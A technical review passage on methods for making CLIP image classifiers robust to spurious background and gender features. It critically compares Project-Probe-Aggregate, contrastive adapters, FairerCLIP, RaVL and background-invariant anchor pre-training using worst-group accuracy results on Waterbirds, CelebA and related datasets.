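*Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) trains a first model by ERM, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first gets wrong. This works best if the first model relies heavily on the spurious feature, since it then misclassifies mostly minority images. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) makes its first model more biased by removing class information.

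Like Chuang and colleagues, the method projects directions out of the image embeddings, but it removes the text directions of the class names rather than background directions. It then fits a linear classifier to the projected embeddings, using the biased training labels.

If a class direction pointed exactly along the bird coordinate of the toy embedding, the projection would leave only the background. The classifier would then misclassify precisely the 240 training images with a mismatched background. In a real embedding such as RN50's, however, the projection removes only two of 1,024 dimensions, so much information about the bird may remain. If the class prompts also contain some background information, the projection removes part of that too.

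The paper supports the idea with a result about linear regression. If $\gamma$ is the weight of the spurious feature before the projection, its weight afterwards is

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s\cdot r_o}{r_s\cdot r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining features can't predict, and $r_o$ is the corresponding part of the removed features' contribution to the prediction. On Waterbirds the two should be positively correlated, because waterbirds usually appear against water backgrounds. The classifier then uses the background to make up for some of the removed bird features.

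The next table shows how well three methods find the worst group in the Waterbirds training set with CLIP RN50.

| Images flagged as minority examples | Share of the worst group found | Share of flagged images in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot mistakes (contrastive adapters) | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| mistakes of an ERM model (JTT) | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| mistakes of the projected model (*Project-Probe-Aggregate*) | 80.4% | 44.3% |

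The first column corresponds to 26, 44 and 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the projected model finds only one more than JTT. But it flags only about 100 images in total, compared with about 180 for JTT. Some of the apparent false alarms may be landbirds on water, which are also minority images, so the last column probably understates how useful the flagged images are.

The second step divides each class into flagged and unflagged images, which gives four pseudo-groups on Waterbirds. A new linear classifier on the original, unprojected embeddings learns to predict the pseudo-group $g$ with the loss

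$$L=-\log\frac{e^{h_g+\tau\ln\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}}}$$

where $h_g$ is the classifier's score for a pseudo-group and $\beta_g$ is that pseudo-group's share of the training set. Large groups get a head start from the added term, so the classifier need not learn a preference for them. With the true groups and $\tau=1$, landbirds on land would start 4.1 units ahead of waterbirds on land, because there are 62 times as many of them. At test time the method leaves the head start out.

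The third step adds the weight vectors of the pseudo-groups in each class. In the toy embedding, the weights for waterbirds on water might be $(1,1)$ and those for waterbirds on land $(1,-1)$. Their sum is $(2,0)$, which gives the background zero weight. The final classifier has one weight vector per class, and training it involves just 4,096 parameters for RN50.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* claims that this way of combining groups minimizes the average error over the groups. But the optimal rule adds the probabilities of a class's groups, whereas adding their scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose that, after correction for group size, the two waterbird groups have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01 and the two landbird groups have 0.20 and 0.19. Adding the probabilities favors "waterbird", 0.61 to 0.39, but multiplying them favors "landbird", 0.038 to 0.006. The two rules agree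 if the bird and the background provide independent evidence, as in the toy embedding, so the method can still work well on embeddings that are roughly additive.

Both the projection and the correction for group size improved WGA. With RN50 on Waterbirds, WGA was 84.3% for the full method, 81.6% without the projection and 54.4% without the correction. The projection mattered much more on CelebA, where the corresponding figures were 91.1%, 70.0% and 29.4%. Replacing the pseudo-groups with the true groups raised WGA only to 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA, so better detection of minority images could add little.

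### The methods side by side

Each cell in the table gives WGA, with average accuracy in brackets, both in percent. The linear probe and the ordinary adapter are trained with ERM. The table also includes Group DRO, which does use group labels in training. Yang et al. and You et al. used the version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336×336-pixel images.

| Method | Results from | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | RN50, Waterbirds | RN50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
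|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | Zhang and Ré | no | no | 36.6 (92.2) | 74.0 (81.9) | 25.7 (87.3) | 62.1 (71.9) |
| linear probe | Zhang and Ré | no | yes | 7.9 (93.5) | 11.9 (94.7) | 65.9 (97.6) | 28.3 (94.7) |
| ordinary adapter | Zhang and Ré | no | yes | 60.8 (96.0) | 36.1 (94.2) | 78.4 (97.8) | 36.7 (94.2) |
| contrastive adapter | Zhang and Ré | no | yes | 83.7 (89.4) | 90.0 (90.7) | 86.9 (96.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |
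| CLIP's own loss | Yang and colleagues | no | yes | 77.1 (81.3) | – | 89.7 (97.2) | – |
| spurious feature named in text | Yang and colleagues | no | yes | 77.5 (84.7) | – | 89.7 (97.1) | – |
| spurious feature labelled in images | Yang and colleagues | yes | yes | 77.5 (83.2) | – | 90.5 (96.9) | – |
| contrastive feature recalibration | You and colleagues | no | yes | 76.9 (77.6) | 73.7 (81.1) | 88.2 (96.8) | 84.8 (87.8) |
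| FairerCLIP, class labels | Dehdashtian and colleagues | no, guessed by CLIP | yes | 75.4 (84.3) | 81.5 (85.0) | 86.0 (92.2) | 85.2 (87.8) |
| FairerCLIP, no class labels | Dehdashtian and colleagues | no, guessed by CLIP | yes | 74.8 (81.4) | 80.4 (84.7) | 78.1 (85.1) | 86.1 (88.0) |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | no | yes | 84.3 (88.3) | 91.1 (92.1) | 87.2 (94.6) | 90.4 (91.0) |
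| Group DRO | You and colleagues | yes | yes | 75.1 (83.8) | 84.1 (89.5) | 90.8 (96.4) | 88.3 (91.2) |

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports a lead of 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.4 on CelebA over contrastive feature recalibration with RN50. But its lead over the older contrastive adapters is only 0.6 and 1.1 points, well within sampling noise. Its clearest advantage is on CelebA with ViT-L/14, where it is 4.3 points ahead of the next-best method that trains without group labels. Even this lead is less than two standard errors if the worst group is the 180 blond men.

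Reruns of the same method can differ by more than the methods differ from each other. You et al. reran contrastive adapters with RN50 and got a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA, far below the original 83.7% and 90.0%. Dehdashtian et al. got 82.5% and 88.4%, close to the original results. Contrastive feature recalibration beats contrastive adapters on RN50 only when compared against You et al.'s rerun.

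Yang and colleagues left out CelebA because they found that CLIP's accuracy did not fall for blond men. A later paper by You and colleagues reports that two versions of their method scored about 75% on CelebA with RN50 and 86% to 88% with ViT-L/14.

Most of the gains in worst-group accuracy come with some loss of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, for example, Project-Probe-Aggregate's average accuracy is 3.0 points below the linear probe's with ViT-L/14 and 5.2 points below it with RN50.

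### How much the validation labels help

All five papers used validation images with group labels to choose settings or to decide when to stop training. The labels help considerably on Waterbirds, where about 600 of the 1,199 validation images are minority images, meaning the background doesn't match the bird. The training set has only 240 such images, and they are unlabelled. Even FairerCLIP without class labels relies on settings chosen with validation labels.

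One experiment in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* did not use them. It tested the method on BAR, a dataset of images of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, each linked to a typical place in the training set but not in the test set. BAR has no validation set, so the researchers used the model from the last training epoch. With RN50, the method's WGA was 76.8%, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot, 58.5% for JTT and 54.9% for ERM. With ViT-L/14, it was 91.5%, compared with 81.7% for zero-shot, 90.2% for JTT and 89.0% for ERM. The method's lead over the best alternative was only 2.4 points with RN50 and 1.3 with ViT-L/14.

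### Recovering a feature that CLIP does not prefer

The linear probe and Project-Probe-Aggregate both end in a linear classifier on the same RN50 embeddings, but their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds are 7.9% and 84.3%, respectively. As with DFR, the high score shows that the core feature can be recovered from the embeddings, not that it outweighs the background in CLIP.

The same conclusion is less certain for methods that retrain the projection layer, because they start from features that CLIP's own projection has not yet compressed and could succeed using information missing from the final embedding. The results in the table also can't show that language supervision makes core features easier to recover, because they all come from encoders trained with captions.

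Recovery also requires some evidence that separates the bird from the background, though very little can be enough. Zhang and Ré trained a contrastive adapter on just 100 Waterbirds images, only one of them from the smallest group, and raised worst-group accuracy 20.8 points above zero-shot, but they also had the validation labels.

As with AFR, looking for a biased model's mistakes can't help when there are no minority images at all. Naming the background would not be sufficient for FairerCLIP either. If bird and background always matched and CLIP recognised every background, $S$ would be the same as $Y$, and the first two terms of the objective would become

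$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,Y)=(1-\tau_I)\,D(Z_I,Y)$$

The penalty would then only rescale the reward, and an embedding of the background would score as well on these terms as an embedding of the bird.

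## Can the image encoder be trained to ignore spurious features?

CLIP's image encoder can learn to ignore most of the background, but only if its training includes the same objects in many different surroundings or marks the parts of the picture to disregard. Ordinary fine-tuning on biased images does neither. The most successful method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), reaches a worst-group accuracy (WGA) above 90% on Waterbirds even when the final classifier is trained without minority images, but the encoder loses much of its ability to recognise scenes.

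### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned a LAION-trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds in two stages. They first trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, then trained the classifier and the encoder together. When the background matched the bird type in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 72.6%, 11 points higher than for a linear probe on the original encoder. When it matched in 100%, worst-group accuracy was 23.8%, about the same as for the probe. In that setting, fine-tuning raised the background sensitivity index from 30.4 to 38.5, meaning that the embeddings moved further when the background changed.

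WiSE-FT tries to keep some of the original model's robustness by averaging its weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, WGA on Waterbirds was 67.0% at 95% correlation and 22.0% at 100%, both slightly lower than with full fine-tuning. Averaging worked better on the task with men and women in kitchens and on construction sites, where it raised WGA from 4.9% to 32.7% at 100% correlation, though zero-shot CLIP scored 48.3%. Zaazou and Thomas used the same $\alpha$ throughout, so a smaller share of the fine-tuned weights might have worked better.

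### Finding the regions that cause errors

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, looked for shortcuts that CLIP learns during fine-tuning on captioned images. Suppose most pictures of butterflies in the fine-tuning data also show flowers. Their method, RaVL, searches for the flowers in a separate validation set, which needs class labels but no group labels:

1. Divide each image into regions and compute an embedding for each region.
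2. Group similar regions into clusters, such as flowers, leaves or wings.
3. For each cluster, take the misclassified images that contain it and find the region in each that best matches the wrong class. Drop the cluster unless, for at least one class, these regions belong to it in a quarter of the images.
4. Rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without them.

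For cluster $c$, the score in the last step is

$$G_c=\sum_y w_y\,\lvert p^y_{\text{in}}-p^y_{\text{out}}\rvert,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n^y_{\text{in}},n^y_{\text{out}})}{n^y_{\text{in}}+n^y_{\text{out}}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of images of class $y$ with and without the cluster. If CLIP recognises 90% of 30 butterflies with flowers and 50% of 70 without, the weight is 0.6 and butterflies add 0.24 to the score.

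The third step helps to exclude core features. CLIP probably also recognises butterflies more easily when their wings are clearly visible, so a test based on accuracy alone could flag wings as spurious. But wings seldom make CLIP mistake another animal for a butterfly, whereas flowers can.

### The test on 654 fine-tuned models

To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues built 620 datasets with planted correlations. Some had red rectangles on pictures of one digit, and others linked two things in photographs, such as people and couches. They fine-tuned CLIP RN50 and RN101 three times on each dataset. They kept only cases where all three runs learned the shortcut, with accuracy differences above 10 points both within the class and in at least one other class.

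This left 654 models, covering 218 of the 1,240 combinations of dataset and encoder. For the photographs, only 121 of 1,040 combinations (12%) passed, so a correlation in the fine-tuning data often did not produce a shortcut this large.

Varma and colleagues then checked the ten regions that RaVL ranked highest for each model. On average, 61.8% contained the planted feature, compared with 21.2% for a random ranking. The four existing methods scored slightly lower than the random ranking, so the reported 191% improvement over the "closest baseline" is an improvement over random. For the strongest shortcuts, with differences above 40 points, RaVL scored 91.1% and the detection method of Yang and colleagues scored 42.0%. The photographs in this test came with correct boxes around the objects, which a user would not normally have.

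RaVL also found associations in released models. CLIP ViT-B/16 was 48.2 points more accurate on fast-food restaurants when the picture showed a shop sign, although a sign is arguably a legitimate clue. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was 15.3 points more accurate on chest X-rays of enlarged hearts when metal clips from clothing were visible, and the clips are harder to justify as a clue.

### Repairing a model with a region-level loss

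Once RaVL has found the spurious regions, it fine-tunes the image encoder with an additional loss and keeps the text encoder frozen. It takes the class $y_i$ of each training image from the caption. Let $s_i(y)$ be the highest similarity between class name $y$ and any region of image $i$ that RaVL has not marked as spurious. One part of the loss is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_y e^{s_i(y)/\tau}+\sum_r\max_y e^{r\cdot w_y/\tau}}$$

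where $r$ runs over the embeddings of the spurious regions in the batch and $w_y$ is the embedding of class name $y$. To lower the loss, the encoder must match at least one other region to the right class and make the spurious regions less similar to every class name. A second part compares the class name with regions from other images.

For example, suppose a wing has a similarity of 0.30 with "butterfly" and 0.20 with the only other class, and a flower's highest similarity with either class is 0.28, with "butterfly". At $\tau=0.07$, the fraction is 0.50. If training lowers the flower's highest similarity to 0.10, the fraction rises to 0.77.

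Varma and colleagues tested the repair on photographs where RaVL had already found the right feature. In the 106 cases where more than 80% of its top regions were correct, worst-group accuracy averaged 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.7% for fine-tuning that showed the minority groups more often. The reported improvement of 8.2% is relative to the 37.7% and amounts to 3.1 percentage points.

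The stronger baseline also used the groups that RaVL had found. Finding and rebalancing these groups was therefore enough to get about two thirds of the 9.8-point gain without the new loss. The loss added 4.7 points for RN101 but only 0.6 for RN50.

RaVL also needs validation images in which the correlation does not hold, because it compares accuracy on images with and without the feature. BAP creates such images by cutting objects out and pasting them onto new backgrounds.

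### How BAP trains the encoder

BAP has two steps. In the first, it pastes object $i$ onto $K$ random backgrounds and computes the embeddings with the original, frozen encoder $f_0$. It then averages them and scales the result to length one:

$$a_i=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_0(x_{i,k})}{\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_0(x_{i,k})\rVert_2}$$

Zaazou and Thomas call this vector an anchor. In the second step, BAP pastes the same object onto new random backgrounds and trains a copy $f$ of the encoder to return the anchor each time:

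$$L=1-\frac{f(\hat x_{i,m})\cdot a_i}{\lVert f(\hat x_{i,m})\rVert_2\,\lVert a_i\rVert_2}$$

Here $\hat x_{i,m}$ is the object on the $m$-th new background. For Waterbirds, Zaazou and Thomas used about 5,000 birds, ten backgrounds for each anchor, and five new backgrounds per bird for training. The loss doesn't contain class labels, but they used the labels to balance the sample.

Because CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive, the average keeps the bird's part and little of any particular background.

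BAP still works with a single background per anchor. At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.1% with one background, 90.9% with four and 92.1% with 16. Averaging within the anchor therefore can't be the main reason BAP works.

The training in the second step also averages out the backgrounds. For an output of length one, the expected loss is lowest when

$$f(\hat x)\propto E[a\mid\hat x]$$

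BAP picks the new background at random, so it carries no information about the anchor's background. The encoder's best prediction is the bird part plus the average background, unless it memorises individual birds. This would explain why even one background per anchor works so well.

### Results against the controls

Zaazou and Thomas compared BAP with a control that used the same composite pictures and amount of computation. The control trained the encoder with the usual classification loss and the true labels of the final task. They then fitted a linear probe on each encoder using the biased images. The table shows WGA in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16, and each column heading gives the share of matching backgrounds. "People" is the task with kitchens and construction sites.

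| Method | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | People, 95% | People, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full fine-tuning | 72.6 | 23.8 | 54.2 | 4.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0 | 22.0 | 57.4 | 32.7 |
| control, composites with labels | 82.7 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 | 75.7 | 74.7 |

BAP does almost equally well at both levels of correlation. When the correlation is 100%, it beats the control by 20.4 points on Waterbirds and 10.1 points on people. At 95%, its lead on people is only 1.9 points, and with SigLIP 2 the control scores slightly higher on people, at 76.2% against 75.8%.

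BAP's lead over the control also depends on the starting CLIP model. In separate runs at 100% correlation, BAP scored between 91.1% and 92.2% on four ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining data. The control, which trains on the composites with ordinary labels, scored about 64% on the LAION and DataComp models, 83.9% on MetaCLIP and 87.4% on OpenAI's model, where it came within 5 points of BAP.

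The control may also lose some of its robustness when the new probe is trained on the biased images. A useful further test would keep the control's original classifier, which was trained on the composites, where backgrounds are random.

BAP also helps without a probe, raising CLIP's zero-shot WGA on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 72.1%. With BAP, CLIP's accuracy was 94% on landbirds and 75% on waterbirds, so the worst group must be waterbirds on one of the two backgrounds, and waterbirds on the other must have scored about 78%. The gap in waterbird accuracy between backgrounds shrank from about 33 points to about 6, though the second figure is inexact because the published results may come from different runs. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the class names and wrong labels rather than the background.

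*Compositional by Design*, listed for ICML 2026, also presents BAP and reports the same main result. It appears to be another version of the same work rather than an independent replication.

### Where the missing examples come from

Zaazou and Thomas describe BAP's result as robustness without minority examples, which is true only of the images that train the linear probe. The composites that train the encoder are made from Caltech-UCSD Birds and Places365, the same collections used to make Waterbirds. They show birds of both classes on many kinds of background, including ocean, pond and rainforest, so they contain the combinations missing from the probe's training set.

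Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird photograph in the Waterbirds validation and test sets from the composites. Waterbirds uses all 11,788 photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds, so this leaves only the 4,795 in its training set. The test birds are therefore new to the encoder, but BAP's training included the probe's training birds on other backgrounds. The filter, as described, does not cover background photographs, so some test backgrounds may also appear in the composites.

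The result on people is better evidence that BAP works on new backgrounds, because Zaazou and Thomas kept the test backgrounds out of both stages of training. They used 50 other kinds of scene for the anchors, such as coasts and classrooms.

BAP also requires the object's location, but rough masks are good enough. At 100% correlation on Waterbirds, WGA was 91.6% with accurate masks, 89.9% with masks that included a margin of the original background, and 90.5% with masks that cut off the bird's edges. Even rectangular boxes gave 82.5%. BAP needs few objects. With 50 birds and at least 16 new backgrounds each, accuracy stayed within 3% of the result for the full set.

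### From collages to photographs

An encoder could do well on Waterbirds by learning to find pasted objects. To check whether BAP also works on ordinary photographs, Zaazou and Thomas used two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal: bramblings and bulbuls, and ptarmigans and prairie chickens. In the probe's training images, each species appeared on only one background.

BAP raised WGA by more than 10 points over the untouched encoder for both pairs. It also did better than full fine-tuning (23.2% and 19.2% with CLIP) and the control (70.4% and 43.9%). Without a probe, BAP raised SigLIP 2's WGA on bramblings and bulbuls from 36.3% to 56.7%.

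These comparisons probably put the control at a disadvantage. It was trained with the same setup as on Waterbirds, where the labels distinguish only waterbirds from landbirds, so its training did not reward preserving the differences between two landbirds. BAP's anchors do differ from bird to bird. A control trained with species labels would be fairer.

The same problem affects an experiment in which Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but only 11.7% for bramblings and bulbuls and 7.1% for ptarmigans and prairie chickens. They conclude that mapping many images to one point suppresses the background, and that the original anchors preserve the detail needed for new images.

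All four species are landbirds, however, so this training pushed them towards a single vector and left the probe little except the background to tell them apart. The average accuracies of 23.1% and 14.7% support this explanation, because an encoder with no useful information would get about half the answers right. The test set contains all the mismatched photographs but only a fifth of the matching ones, so a classifier that used only the background would score about 17% if the groups were originally the same size.

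The collapse is therefore good evidence that anchors preserve differences between species, but not that random targets fail on all real photographs. Testing the encoder on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds would show whether they do.

A test with vehicles gives stronger evidence of transfer. Zaazou and Thomas used BAP to train a CLIP ConvNeXt on composites of cars, buses, bicycles and other vehicles, but not trucks or motorbikes. They then fitted probes to real photographs in which the background always matched the class, such as cars on grass and trucks on water. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points for cars against trucks, and the pattern was similar for bicycles against motorbikes. The encoder had learned to disregard backgrounds even for vehicles it had not seen in the composites.

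### What the encoder loses

BAP trains the encoder to give the same output whatever the background, so it removes information that other tasks may need. Zaazou and Thomas measured zero-shot accuracy on 24 kinds of scene before and after BAP training on birds. The average fell from 89% to 27%. Accuracy on classrooms fell from 93% to 0%, and on oceans from 81% to 1%. Accuracy fell less on scenes with a prominent object, from 93% to 81% on igloos and from 97% to 70% on windmills.

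This makes BAP a poor choice for a general-purpose encoder. Zaazou and Thomas recommend it for specialised tasks such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. They also suggest using it on medical images, where it could remove the influence of the scanner. That may be harder, because a scanner can leave traces in the part of the image that shows the organ, and these would remain after the background is removed.

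Neither BAP nor RaVL is suited to gender as a spurious feature in CelebA. Varma and colleagues designed RaVL for local features and say it can't handle gender or brightness.

Further fine-tuning can also easily undo BAP's robustness. When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned the encoder on the biased Waterbirds images after BAP, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, so they advise keeping the encoder frozen and training only a classifier on top.
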